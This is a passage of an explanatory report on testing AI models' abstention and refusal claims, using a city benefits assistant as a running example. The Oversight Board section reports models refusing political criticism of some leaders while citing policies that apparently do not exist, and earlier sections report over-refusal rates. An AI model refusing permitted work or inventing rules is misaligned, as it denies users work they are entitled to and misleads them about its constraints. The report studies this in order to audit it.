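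A human check favoured the Llama judge, but not decisively. One author reviewed 50 XSTest replies, described as cases where the two judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Those counts total 88, so the author must have agreed with both judges on at least 38 replies. The judges can't have labelled those replies differently unless the check merged some of the three categories.

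Refusal rates also depended on the benchmark. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts in OR-Bench, a set of borderline requests, but only 1.56% of those in XSTest. Teuken-7B refused 4.62% in OR-Bench and 11.11% in XSTest. Because the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite order, neither gives a reliable estimate of the over-refusal rate among people asking about benefits. The audited models are now old and the prompts were all in English, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

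### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If the tester knows how often a grader errs, the tester can correct the observed rate. For refusals, the grader's *sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its *specificity* is the share of other replies that it labels as something else. The refusals it reports are a mixture of correct labels and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

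Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders.

If a grader has 97% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and an assistant truly refuses 99% of prohibited requests, the observed refusal rate is 0.97 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 96.1%. Without the correction, the assistant appears to break claim B. Even an assistant that refused every prohibited request would score only 97% on average. The error is larger for the other half of the claim. A true over-refusal rate of 2% would appear as 6.8%, because the grader wrongly counts 5% of the helpful replies as refusals.

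The correction depends on accurate estimates of the grader's error rates. If sensitivity were actually 98%, the same observed 96.1% would imply a true refusal rate of 97.9%, and claim B would fail. A one-point error in sensitivity can therefore use up the claim's entire margin.

The confidence interval has to include this uncertainty. Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity, o for the observed rate and r for the corrected one. If the grader labels n replies, and people have checked it on m₁ true refusals and m₀ other replies, then the approximate variance of r is

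[o(1 − o)/n + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / (s + c − 1)²

Suppose the grader labels 2,000 replies and people check it on 200 refusals and 200 other replies. With the error rates above, the 95% margin is about ±2.7 percentage points, compared with ±0.9 if the error rates were known exactly. Grading more replies automatically would barely help, since the margin would still be ±2.5 with an unlimited supply. Checking 380 refusals and 20 other replies would reduce it to about ±2.1, because at a 99% refusal rate nearly all the uncertainty comes from sensitivity. (These margins are rough so close to 100%, where binomial intervals are more reliable.)

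For claim B's 99%, human labels alone may be better than a model grader. If people labelled 400 randomly chosen replies, the margin would be about ±1.0 percentage points. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected model grader beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited automatic grading. By their condition, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity would need both to exceed 99% if the true rate were 99%, but only about 85% if it were 50%.

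A weak grader makes all of this worse because the divisor, s + c − 1, becomes small. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites work from epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. The correction also fails if the grader detects nothing, as happened in *Catching One in Five* (2026), where a grader reported no defects in one set of conversations.

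Distribution shift affects the grader as well as the assistant. Lee and colleagues show that this correction still works when the true rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but either may change if refusals are worded differently. Suppose residents start writing in Somali, and the grader's sensitivity on the replies drops to 90%. If the tester kept using the English error rates, an assistant that still refuses 99% of prohibited requests would get a corrected rate of 91.5%, and the tester would wrongly attribute the grader's errors to the assistant.

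### What to agree before testing

Tester and supplier should settle the coding rules in writing before either sees any results. For the benefits assistant, the rules might include these:

| Reply | Claim A | Prohibited request | Permitted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, then a full answer | Answer, marked right or wrong | Not refused | Not refused |
| Some help, with the rest withheld on policy grounds | Answer if it says whether the resident qualifies, or for how much | Not refused | Over-refusal |
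| Bare referral that says the assistant is unsure | Abstention | Refused | Abstention |
| Bare referral with no reason | Abstention | Refused | Over-refusal |
| Blank because a filter stopped it | Unanswered | Refused | Over-refusal |
| Blank because of an error or the token limit | Rerun once, then unanswered | Rerun once, then report separately | Rerun once, then report separately |
| Written refusal after a prohibited action | Unanswered | Not refused | Does not arise |

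Some of these choices are debatable. For example, counting an unexplained referral against the supplier under both claims is strict, but it removes the temptation to pick the more convenient label later.

Testers also need people to label a sample of replies without seeing the model's name or the grader's verdict. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* did this with 100 replies and allowed "unsure" as a label. It oversampled the replies that graders were most likely to get wrong. This is a good way to find mistakes in the rules, but it would understate the grader's accuracy if testers put the results straight into the correction formula. A sample used in the formula should be random within each true label, or testers should reweight it, and it should come from the same languages, topics and serving configuration as the test.

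Finally, a second grader should label the same replies, ideally a model from a different developer. Gupta and colleagues found that two graders agreed 97.4% of the time on whether replies were refusals, but both were Claude models and could make the same mistakes. The agreement should also specify who decides when the graders differ. With only ten failures allowed per thousand prohibited requests, it is practical for people to read every disputed reply.

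## Whether decisions follow the stated rule

Suppose the tester and the supplier have agreed on the labels, and the benefits assistant abstains on 30% of questions, as the supplier said it would. The supplier says this is because the assistant answers only when it is more than 85% likely to be right. The 30% rate doesn't confirm that rule, because many other rules would produce the same rate.

### From a rate to a rule

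The argument runs as follows:

1. Different rules can produce the same rate on one set of inputs. An assistant that declines every question longer than 60 words also abstains on 30% of questions, if 30% of them are that long. If the long questions happen to be the hard ones, its selective risk could match as well.
2. Rules that agree on one set of inputs can disagree on another.
3. The tester has measured the rate and has not observed the rule.
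4. So the tester can't tell from the rate alone what the assistant will do with different inputs.

If the city limited its web form to 60 words and residents shortened the same questions to fit, an assistant with the 85% rule would decline roughly the same questions as before. One with the length rule would answer everything, and its selective risk would rise from 5% to the base error rate of 15.5%.

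Premise 2 matters less if the test inputs are varied. Two rules that give the same rates for every topic, length and language are probably similar, so a tester who breaks the rates down this way learns something about the rule.

The city needs to know why the assistant declines questions when someone has to rely on an old measurement for new inputs, because a measured rate may not carry over to them if the rule behind it is unknown. If the inputs and serving configuration stay the same, or the tester can keep sampling live traffic, it is enough to know whether the answers are right, which is what residents care about.

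A rule carries over to a new mix of questions, at least in part. If a system answers only when its true probability of being right exceeds t, then on average more than a share t of its answers will be right, whatever the mix, because an average of numbers above t is also above t. He, He and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, but caution that it describes an ideal system, since a real one may misjudge its chances. The rule doesn't protect coverage, which a harder mix of questions would lower. For claim A, a 95% rule would keep the error limit under any mix, but the supplier's 85% rule would only keep selective risk below 15%.

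### Stating the threshold in the prompt

To check whether a model follows a threshold, the tester has to know the threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose stating it in the prompt. They are concerned that most benchmarks mark an abstention as wrong, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. Of the ten influential evaluations they reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. Other tests penalise errors, but usually without telling the model the penalty.

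Under the proposed rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, which are the payoffs of Chow's rule. The prompt can instead state an equivalent penalty of t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention, so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 points. The two versions must agree. Moon points out that *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint, paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2 in one example, which implies a threshold of 67%. A supplier who made the same mistake would be stating two different rules that a model could not both follow.

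A tester can vary the stated threshold while keeping the questions fixed. If a model's confidence in its answers doesn't depend on the threshold, a compliant model that declines a question at 0.5 must also decline it at 0.9, so raising the threshold can't make it answer more often. These conditions are necessary for compliance but not sufficient, since a model that always abstains meets both.

Kalai and colleagues tested the rule on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, as they should, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Constant abstention earns zero on the penalty scale, while the models scored between −0.05 and −0.31 at 0.75 and between −1.01 and −1.50 at 0.9. A model could follow the rule and still score below zero if it overestimates the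 probability that its answers are correct.

An acknowledged limit of the proposal is that users rarely state a confidence threshold, and no resident asking about housing payments will do so. The city could still put a threshold in the assistant's system prompt, where the tester could vary it.

### What moved abstention in small open models

Moon ran the most detailed test of this kind, on 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three training stages of four open models: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon fixed the main hypotheses and tests in advance, although the evidence for this is mostly Moon's own record. An outside timestamp shows only that the plan existed before grading began.

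Moon tested 500 short factual questions at each stated threshold, with and without an added prompt line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". Average abstention rates were as follows.

| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise. A tester who saw only the 91% figure might have concluded that these models follow a 75% threshold.

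The added line both specifies the abstention reply and restricts the format, and the design can't fully separate these effects. Specifying the reply is the more likely cause, because a request for brevity alone gave 9% abstention at the 0.75 threshold, while permission to say "I don't know" gave 55% with no threshold.

The flat abstention rate of 91% to 93% could in principle come from models that follow the rule but put their confidence in almost every answer below 50%. Such models would have to be badly calibrated, because a 0.5 threshold on a recalibrated confidence score answered 46% of the same questions and got 71% of those right. Abstention also had little room to rise above 93%, but in four other models, where it was between 38% and 66%, it rose by at most 3.4 points.

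Individual decisions give stronger evidence. Moon compared each model's decisions on the same question, without the added line, at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average, 13.5% of questions had at least one reversal, in which the model declined at a lower threshold and answered at a higher one. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% across checkpoints. A policy that applies a threshold to fixed beliefs cannot produce these reversals. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might have changed the models' beliefs, and that some reversals could be noise.

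Moon tested whether the models departed from the rule only because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. The test showed each model its own answer to a question, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The score was how much more readily the model gave the answer at a threshold of 0.5 than at 0.9 when the stated probability lay between the two, minus the same difference when both thresholds called for the same action. The average score was 0.037, where a model that followed the rule exactly would score 1 and one that ignored the threshold would score 0.

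That figure may overstate the failure. A model with its thresholds in the right places would also score well below 1 if its willingness to answer rose only gradually. Moon calculates 0.22 for one such response and 0.05 for a more gradual one. Some models' decisions also depended on their own opinion of the answer as well as the stated probability. When the prompt contained no actual question, the average rose to 0.18, so a few of these models could partly apply a threshold in the abstract but mostly failed to when they had their own answer to consider.

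### Moving the threshold outside the model, or training it in

A separate program can apply the threshold when a model does not. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its earlier answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the reply into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage therefore could not rise as the threshold increased. It was 46% at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, while the models with the added line answered 7% to 9% of questions at every threshold.

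This method controls coverage, but its accuracy depends on the labelled questions. Half of Moon's questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which covers both popular and obscure subjects. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the program answered 29% of questions and scored worse than both constant abstention and the added line. When Moon fitted it on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, the program was cautious and did better than the added line at 0.5, with no clear difference at 0.75. The same self-assessment evidently meant a lower chance of being right on PopQA than on TriviaQA. A supplier who set the benefits assistant's threshold on housing questions could make the same mistake with disability questions, even if the program applied its rule perfectly.

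Moon also trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 to decide according to the stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.3, which was not in the training data, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. When Moon added a sentence to the prompt asking the model to keep its reply to a few words, the share of questions answered at 0.75 rose to about 93% in both versions.

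An operator could easily add such a sentence, for example to make replies fit on a phone. The sentence has nothing to do with confidence, and a tester who had checked the assistant without it would have no warning of its effect.

Training can improve on this. He and colleagues explained why an earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed. The training method compared several replies to the same question and divided the differences in reward by their spread. When a group contained only right and wrong replies, a larger penalty for errors increased the differences and the spread by the same factor, so the division cancelled the penalty's effect. This left the model with almost no signal about which threshold applied. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable.

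The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did adapt to the stated target. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy among the answers from about 68% to 81%. But 81% is well short of the 90% the prompt asked for. A supplier could truthfully say that the model adapts to the stated target, but the claim a buyer cares about, that the model meets the target, would be false.

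### Whether larger models do better

Moon's study covers short factual questions and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so it provides little direct evidence about frontier systems. Larger models in the study sometimes responded more to a supplied probability. But the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Phi-4, which scored 0.46 and 0.31 on that test, changed their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points when deciding about their own answers.

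Studies of larger models have produced conflicting results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points for ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. The models' abstention rates barely changed with the penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that they mostly got wrong. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

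The models' stated confidence contained useful information. When Wang and colleagues applied the correct threshold to it themselves, GPT-5-mini's average penalty-adjusted score at high penalties on that benchmark rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none reached zero, the score for always abstaining. Most of the ten were smaller or cheaper models, and a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever drives its decisions.

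Kumaran, Daw and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B factual questions with four options, and first measured each model's confidence when it could not abstain. This confidence predicted later abstention far better than the question's topic or the availability of relevant information did. In Gemma, boosting the internal activity associated with confidence reduced abstention and suppressing it increased abstention, which is causal evidence that confidence drives the decision.

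When Kumaran and colleagues told the models to answer only above a stated confidence threshold, abstention rose with the threshold but did not follow it exactly. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, even though blind guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

How the prompt states the rule may explain part of the disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues told the models to choose an answer, rate their confidence and compare it with a given threshold, while Wang and colleagues stated a penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. I-CALM (Zong and colleagues, 2026), which Moon discusses, found that the reward for abstaining affected selective answering much more than the penalty for errors did. Moon's small models mostly ignored a threshold even when it was given directly, so size or training probably matters too. Nobody has yet run Moon's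 full set of tests on a frontier model.

### Three checks

Moon recommends separately reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to the rule, and which items it answers. The tester could check each of these for the benefits assistant.

1. How often does it decline? The tester measures coverage in the live configuration, then again after harmless changes to the prompt, such as a request for short replies. A large change means that the rate depends on wording.
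2. Do its decisions respond to the rule? The tester puts the same questions to the assistant with thresholds of, say, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 in the system prompt, and counts the questions it declines at a lower threshold but answers at a higher one.
3. Which questions does it decline? The tester obtains the withheld drafts, or makes the assistant answer everything, and compares their error rate with that of the answers it gave.

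The second check needs a baseline for random variation. With sampling on, OLMo 3 made the same decision in all five attempts on only 45 of Moon's 100 test questions. The tester should therefore run each question several times at each threshold, and compare how often decisions change between thresholds with how often they change at the same threshold. If the supplier won't allow changes to the system prompt, the tester can instead vary how much the assistant knows by inducing uncertainty.

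The invented assistant does well on the third check, because it would have got 40% of the withheld questions wrong (120 of 300), compared with 5% of those it answered. Figures from Kalai and colleagues show that a real model can do well on this check and still be unreliable. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of the questions and got 43% of its answers right. When the prompt told it never to abstain, only about 9% of the additional answers were right. The questions it had declined were therefore mostly ones it would have got wrong, but 57% of the answers it chose to give were also wrong, so it should have declined many more.

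This check is also the most sensitive to grading. Moon compared the models' decisions with a ranking based on their self-assessments, holding the number of abstentions fixed. On average, the models withheld more correct answers than the ranking would have, but the result reversed between checkpoints and varied with how answers that differed between prompts were treated. A tester should repeat the comparison with a second grader before relying on the result.

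### Refusals that no published policy explains

The same reasoning applies to refusals, where the stated rule is a policy instead of a threshold. Changing a fact that is irrelevant under the policy should leave the refusal rate unchanged, while changing a decisive fact should change the decision.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes close to a test of this kind. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, sent seven types of request to ten models from six companies. The requests concerned four leaders or institutions in each of ten places. Five of these places enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board sent each request five times and received 13,524 usable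 replies. All the requests were in English, from an internet address in Australia, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off.

Two of the requests, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, asked for critical material. The models refused 14% of these for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. Measured against human labels, the automatic classifiers correctly identified 97.6% of refusals and 97.3% of other replies. Correcting for those error rates would change the figures to about 12% and 33%, so grading errors don't explain the gap.

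The result is less precise than the number of replies suggests, because the replies concern only ten places, which the Board selected deliberately. Using a statistical model that allowed for differences between places, models and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with an interval from 2.8 to 27. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but its direction is fairly clear.

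Refusal rates differed significantly between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions only for requests for critical material. Models refused requests for content that justified or satirised violence at similar rates in permissive (94%) and restrictive (92%) jurisdictions, as expected under a general rule against violent content. They refused 41% of requests for political opinions in both groups.

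The models often cited a policy when they refused, but the Board reports that, as far as it could tell, the rules they cited did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and in one reply extended the refusal to "any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro also cited a general rule against criticising world leaders when it refused flyers about Xi, yet it wrote every flyer requested about Trump.

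Local law is also a possible explanation, since the companies' terms require users to obey it, but it fits the results poorly. The requests came from Australia, where such flyers are legal. Claude Sonnet 4 also refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, against 7.5% for the other permissive places. A policy of protecting protesters from reprisals would better explain refusing flyers than limericks, and refusals were more common for flyers. But it would not explain the Taiwan result, and the Board identifies no company that has published such a policy.

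The gap also varies between models. GPT-5.2 refused 23% and 24% of these requests in the two groups, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive jurisdictions and 30% for restrictive ones. (Some of the Board's figures for individual models conflict. The Board reports in its text that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, but lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan in a table.) The Board does not claim to know the cause, which could be training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

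A tester can apply the method to claim B by writing two sets of paired requests. In the first set, the requests in each pair differ only in something the policy ignores, such as the resident's nationality or the presence of the word "fraud". In the second set, they differ in a single fact that makes one of them prohibited, such as whether the income on a declaration matches the payslip. Whatever its overall refusal rate, an assistant that follows the policy makes the same decision on both requests in each pair from the first set and different decisions in each pair from the second.

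### Stated judgement and action

Asking a model what its policy requires can't replace these tests, because the model may not act on its stated judgement. The models that Wang and colleagues tested gave confidence figures that could have improved their decisions, yet they often answered when, by those figures, they should have abstained. The same could happen with refusals.

Suppose a tester shows the benefits assistant 1,000 requests and asks which ones its policy prohibits, and the assistant classifies 99% of them correctly. It might still draft a false declaration of income for a resident who requests one, even if it describes doing so as harmful when the tester asks. To find out whether the assistant would refuse, the tester has to make the requests and check what it does.

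## Why abstention and refusal change under distribution shift

Even if the benefits assistant follows its stated threshold, its error rate can double when residents start asking different questions. The error rate can also change on identical questions if the operator alters the serving configuration, and refusal rates are no more stable.

### A fixed threshold and a changed mix

Suppose the assistant's answers to easy questions are wrong 2% of the time, and its answers to hard ones 12% of the time. While hard questions account for 20% of the answers, selective risk is

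0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 12% = 4%

and claim A's 5% limit holds. Then a change in the law brings in more complicated cases, and hard questions rise to 60% of the answers. Selective risk becomes

0.40 × 2% + 0.60 × 12% = 8%

although the assistant treats every question exactly as before.

The threshold of 0.85 allows this because it sets a minimum confidence for each answer but doesn't fix the average. The assistant is nearly certain of most of its answers to easy questions, while many of its answers to hard ones barely pass the threshold. The error rate can therefore exceed its limit even if the confidence score is perfectly calibrated.

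Coverage usually falls as well, because the assistant withholds answers to hard questions more often. The table uses assumed answer rates of 90% for easy questions and 45% for hard ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Asked (easy, hard) | 4,000 and 2,000 | 1,500 and 4,500 |
| Answered (easy, hard) | 3,600 and 900 | 1,350 and 2,025 |
| Wrong (easy, hard) | 72 and 108 | 27 and 243 |
| Coverage | 75% | 56% |
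| Selective risk | 4% | 8% |

After the change, the assistant fails both halves of claim A.

If the supplier publishes coverage and error rates for each group of questions, the city can calculate, without running a new test, how a change of mix affects overall coverage and selective risk. In this example, selective risk passes 5% once more than 30% of the answered questions are hard, and it cannot exceed 12%, the error rate for the worse group.

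### Telling the causes apart

That prediction fails if the error rates within the groups change. This happens when new material causes the assistant to make confident errors, or when a new serving configuration changes its decisions on the same questions.

Suppose the city measures a selective risk of 8% where the supplier measured 4%. The tester can first rerun the supplier's questions in the live configuration. If the selective risk on those questions is now also 8%, the configuration is the likely cause. If it is still 4%, the tester separates the city's results for easy and hard questions. If the error rates are 2% on easy questions and 12% on hard ones, the change in mix explains the whole increase. But the selective risk could also be 8% if hard questions made up only a third of the answers and 20% of those answers were wrong. Then the assistant is doing worse on hard questions than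 it did in the supplier's test, and reweighting the supplier's results would not have revealed this.

The tester has to define the groups by something visible before grading, such as the topic or the number of benefits. If the groups are too broad, a change in the mix within one group will look like a new kind of error. The causes can also occur together, for instance when an operator switches to a cheaper configuration just as a new benefit starts.

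### Confident errors on new material

Kamath, Jia and Liang made an early measurement of this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They tested a model trained on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other datasets. The model correctly answered about 81% of the SQuAD questions, but only 18% to 48% of those from the other datasets.

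The model was less confident on unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to reflect how much less accurate it was on them. At a confidence of 0.6, its answers were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. A single confidence threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. To keep 80% of its answers right, the model could answer only 48% of the mixture of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions.

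Raw confidence ranked answers reasonably well within each source, so it did much better when all the questions came from one source. It failed when the system had to compare a familiar question with an unfamiliar one, as it would nearly always have to do with live traffic at a benefits office.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small second model to predict whether each answer was right, using the first model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Some of its training examples came from an unfamiliar dataset, but never the one used in the test. Coverage at 80% accuracy rose from 48% to 56%. A version trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%, so the unfamiliar examples contributed only a small part of the gain. Ranking every right answer above every wrong one would have given 75%.

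The benefit also depended on which datasets they paired. Examples from TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, which uses similar web snippets, but no other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, where the model has to combine several facts. The threshold that Moon fitted on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA failed in a similar way. A supplier who uses examples of some new topics to prepare for others is relying on those topics being similar.

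Some of the apparent overconfidence came from the grading. In a sample of 100 confident errors on TriviaQA, 62 were acceptable alternative answers or differed slightly from the expected wording. A tester who finds confident errors on new material should read some of them before concluding that the model was wrong.

### SHIFT-JEV's ten test environments

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested three newer, small open-weight models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini) on tasks where the model picks from a list of options, such as routing a customer's message. Of their ten shifted environments, three came from new domains, two changed how often each option was correct, and one included many requests that fitted none of the listed topics. The other four altered the options by reordering them, rewording them, adding a near-duplicate or removing the correct one.

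New domains hurt performance most. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy fell from 73% on familiar tasks to 18% on Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages with 77 possible intents. Its calibration error on Banking77, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.47. Changing how often each option was correct did not reduce accuracy, because the two environments with this change used a news-sorting task that was easier than the average familiar task.

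Fine-tuning on familiar tasks and then rescaling the confidence scores improved calibration. Average calibration error under shift fell from 0.289 to 0.087 for the smaller Qwen model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy under shift stayed at about 80%, so it made about as many mistakes as before but was less confident in them.

Saeed and colleagues then set a target of at most 10% errors among the answers given, and compared several rules for abstaining:

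- Maximum probability: answer if the top option's probability is high enough.
- Conformal sets: list the plausible options, using a method designed to include the correct one at a chosen rate, and answer only if the list has one entry.
- Learned score: predict errors from the probabilities, the gap between the top two options and the number of options.
- Full SHIFT-JEV: add further signals to the learned score, and use a stricter threshold for inputs that look unfamiliar.

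Each rule had 27 tests, one for each combination of nine environments and three training runs. The tests exclude the environment with the correct option removed, because every answer there is wrong.

| Rule | Tests over 10%, 0.6B | Tests over 10%, 4B | Average coverage, 0.6B | Average coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 15 | 5 | 43.4% | 55.5% |
| Conformal sets | 14 | 9 | 53.6% | 73.8% |
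| Learned score | 5 | 3 | 37.9% | 55.8% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 4 | 6 | 33.3% | 60.1% |

For the smaller model, the learned score exceeded the target a third as often as maximum probability did, with coverage only about five points lower. This is probably because a probability of 0.6 means something different with 77 options than with four. Conformal sets did badly partly because they control a different rate, the share of all inputs for which the list contains the correct option. The gap between the learned score and full SHIFT-JEV is too small to interpret, especially because the three runs shared their test items.

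An input's distance from familiar examples separated right answers from wrong ones little or no better than chance, with a ROC AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that looked familiar. If the benefits assistant declined every question that looked new, it would withhold many good answers and still give some bad ones.

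At a stricter target of 5%, full SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit. But it answered none of the shifted inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one, so it would have failed a coverage floor.

No confidence threshold could have fixed the hardest cases, because between 30% and 60% of the smaller model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong on Banking77 and a set of financial tweets. When the correct option was missing, full SHIFT-JEV abstained only about 40% of the time with either model and otherwise gave a wrong answer.

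One monitoring tool in the study would suit an operator without labels for live traffic. It compares how often the model picks each option in a window of 50 inputs with how often it picked that option before. It detected 95% to 99% of the changes in option frequency, while monitors based on confidence or unfamiliarity missed them. The tool can warn the city that the mix has changed, but it can't show whether the answers have become worse.

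### Scores designed for shift

Researchers have also tried to build confidence scores that keep working on new inputs. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from a result in statistics that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933. Applied to abstention, the best score for an input x is the likelihood ratio

s(x) = p_c(x) / p_w(x)

where p_c(x) is how common inputs like x are among those the model gets right, and p_w(x) is how common they are among those it gets wrong. Of all rules that withhold the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. It ranks inputs in the same order as Chow's rule, because the odds of being right are this ratio multiplied by a constant.

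Nobody knows the true ratio, so Heng and Soh estimate it from how close a new input is to training examples the model got right and how close it is to those it got wrong. Their best scores combine this with the gap between the model's two highest raw outputs, an existing measure of confidence.

They tested the scores on ImageNet photographs and six shifted versions, including sketches and corrupted images. They report a version of the area under the risk-coverage curve, scaled so that 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 means a ranking no better than random.

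| Score | ImageNet | Average with six shifted sets | Shifted Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.542 | 0.387 | 0.401 |
| Gap between top two outputs | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.410 |
| Nearest-neighbour ratio plus gap | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.394 |

The image results use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the review results use a small language model. On images, the combined score is clearly the best of the three, but the simple gap alone achieves most of the improvement. The improvement is at least as large on ordinary ImageNet, so the method seems to improve ranking in general more than it corrects for shift specifically. On reviews it barely helped, and even the best combination tried reached only 0.387. Heng and Soh leave generative language models to future work, so we can infer little from their results about an assistant that writes free-text advice.

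A second approach makes the score depend directly on similar training examples. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) computes the score from the model's usual output, the distance to the nearest training example, and the number of nearest training examples in a row that the model classified correctly and in the same way as the new input. An input far from all the training data gets the lowest possible confidence.

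Schmaltz, of Reexpress AI, trained classifiers on film reviews with a target of 95% accuracy, then tested them on social media posts. With Phi-3.5 as the underlying model, the classifier using ordinary probabilities answered 96% of the posts and got 78% of those right, while the one using the new score answered 1% and got them all right. With Mixtral, the classifier using ordinary probabilities answered 99% and got 68% of those right, while the one using the new score answered 2% and got 95% of those right.

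These scores therefore protected accuracy mainly through abstention on nearly every post. Coverage on new film reviews was still 68% and 74%, so the abstention was mostly due to the shift. Such low coverage might suit a system with a person ready to handle the rest, but it could not satisfy claim A's coverage floor. Another method in the comparison abstained less often. With Mixtral, it answered 12% of the posts and was right on 96% of those, though only 79% of its "negative" verdicts were correct.

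### Falling coverage in eye clinics

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness, shows how coverage depends on working conditions and on how people count it. Screening systems examine photographs of the eye and abstain by rejecting those too poor to grade. A rejection usually means another appointment for the patient.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested one such system, IDx-DR, at ten primary care sites in the United States. Existing staff took the photographs after standardised training. Of the 852 patients with a completed reference grading, 819 (96.1%) received a result from the system.

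Google's system was used in more difficult conditions in Thailand. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics and described how local conditions affected the system's performance. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review article in Retinal Physician, reports rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand.

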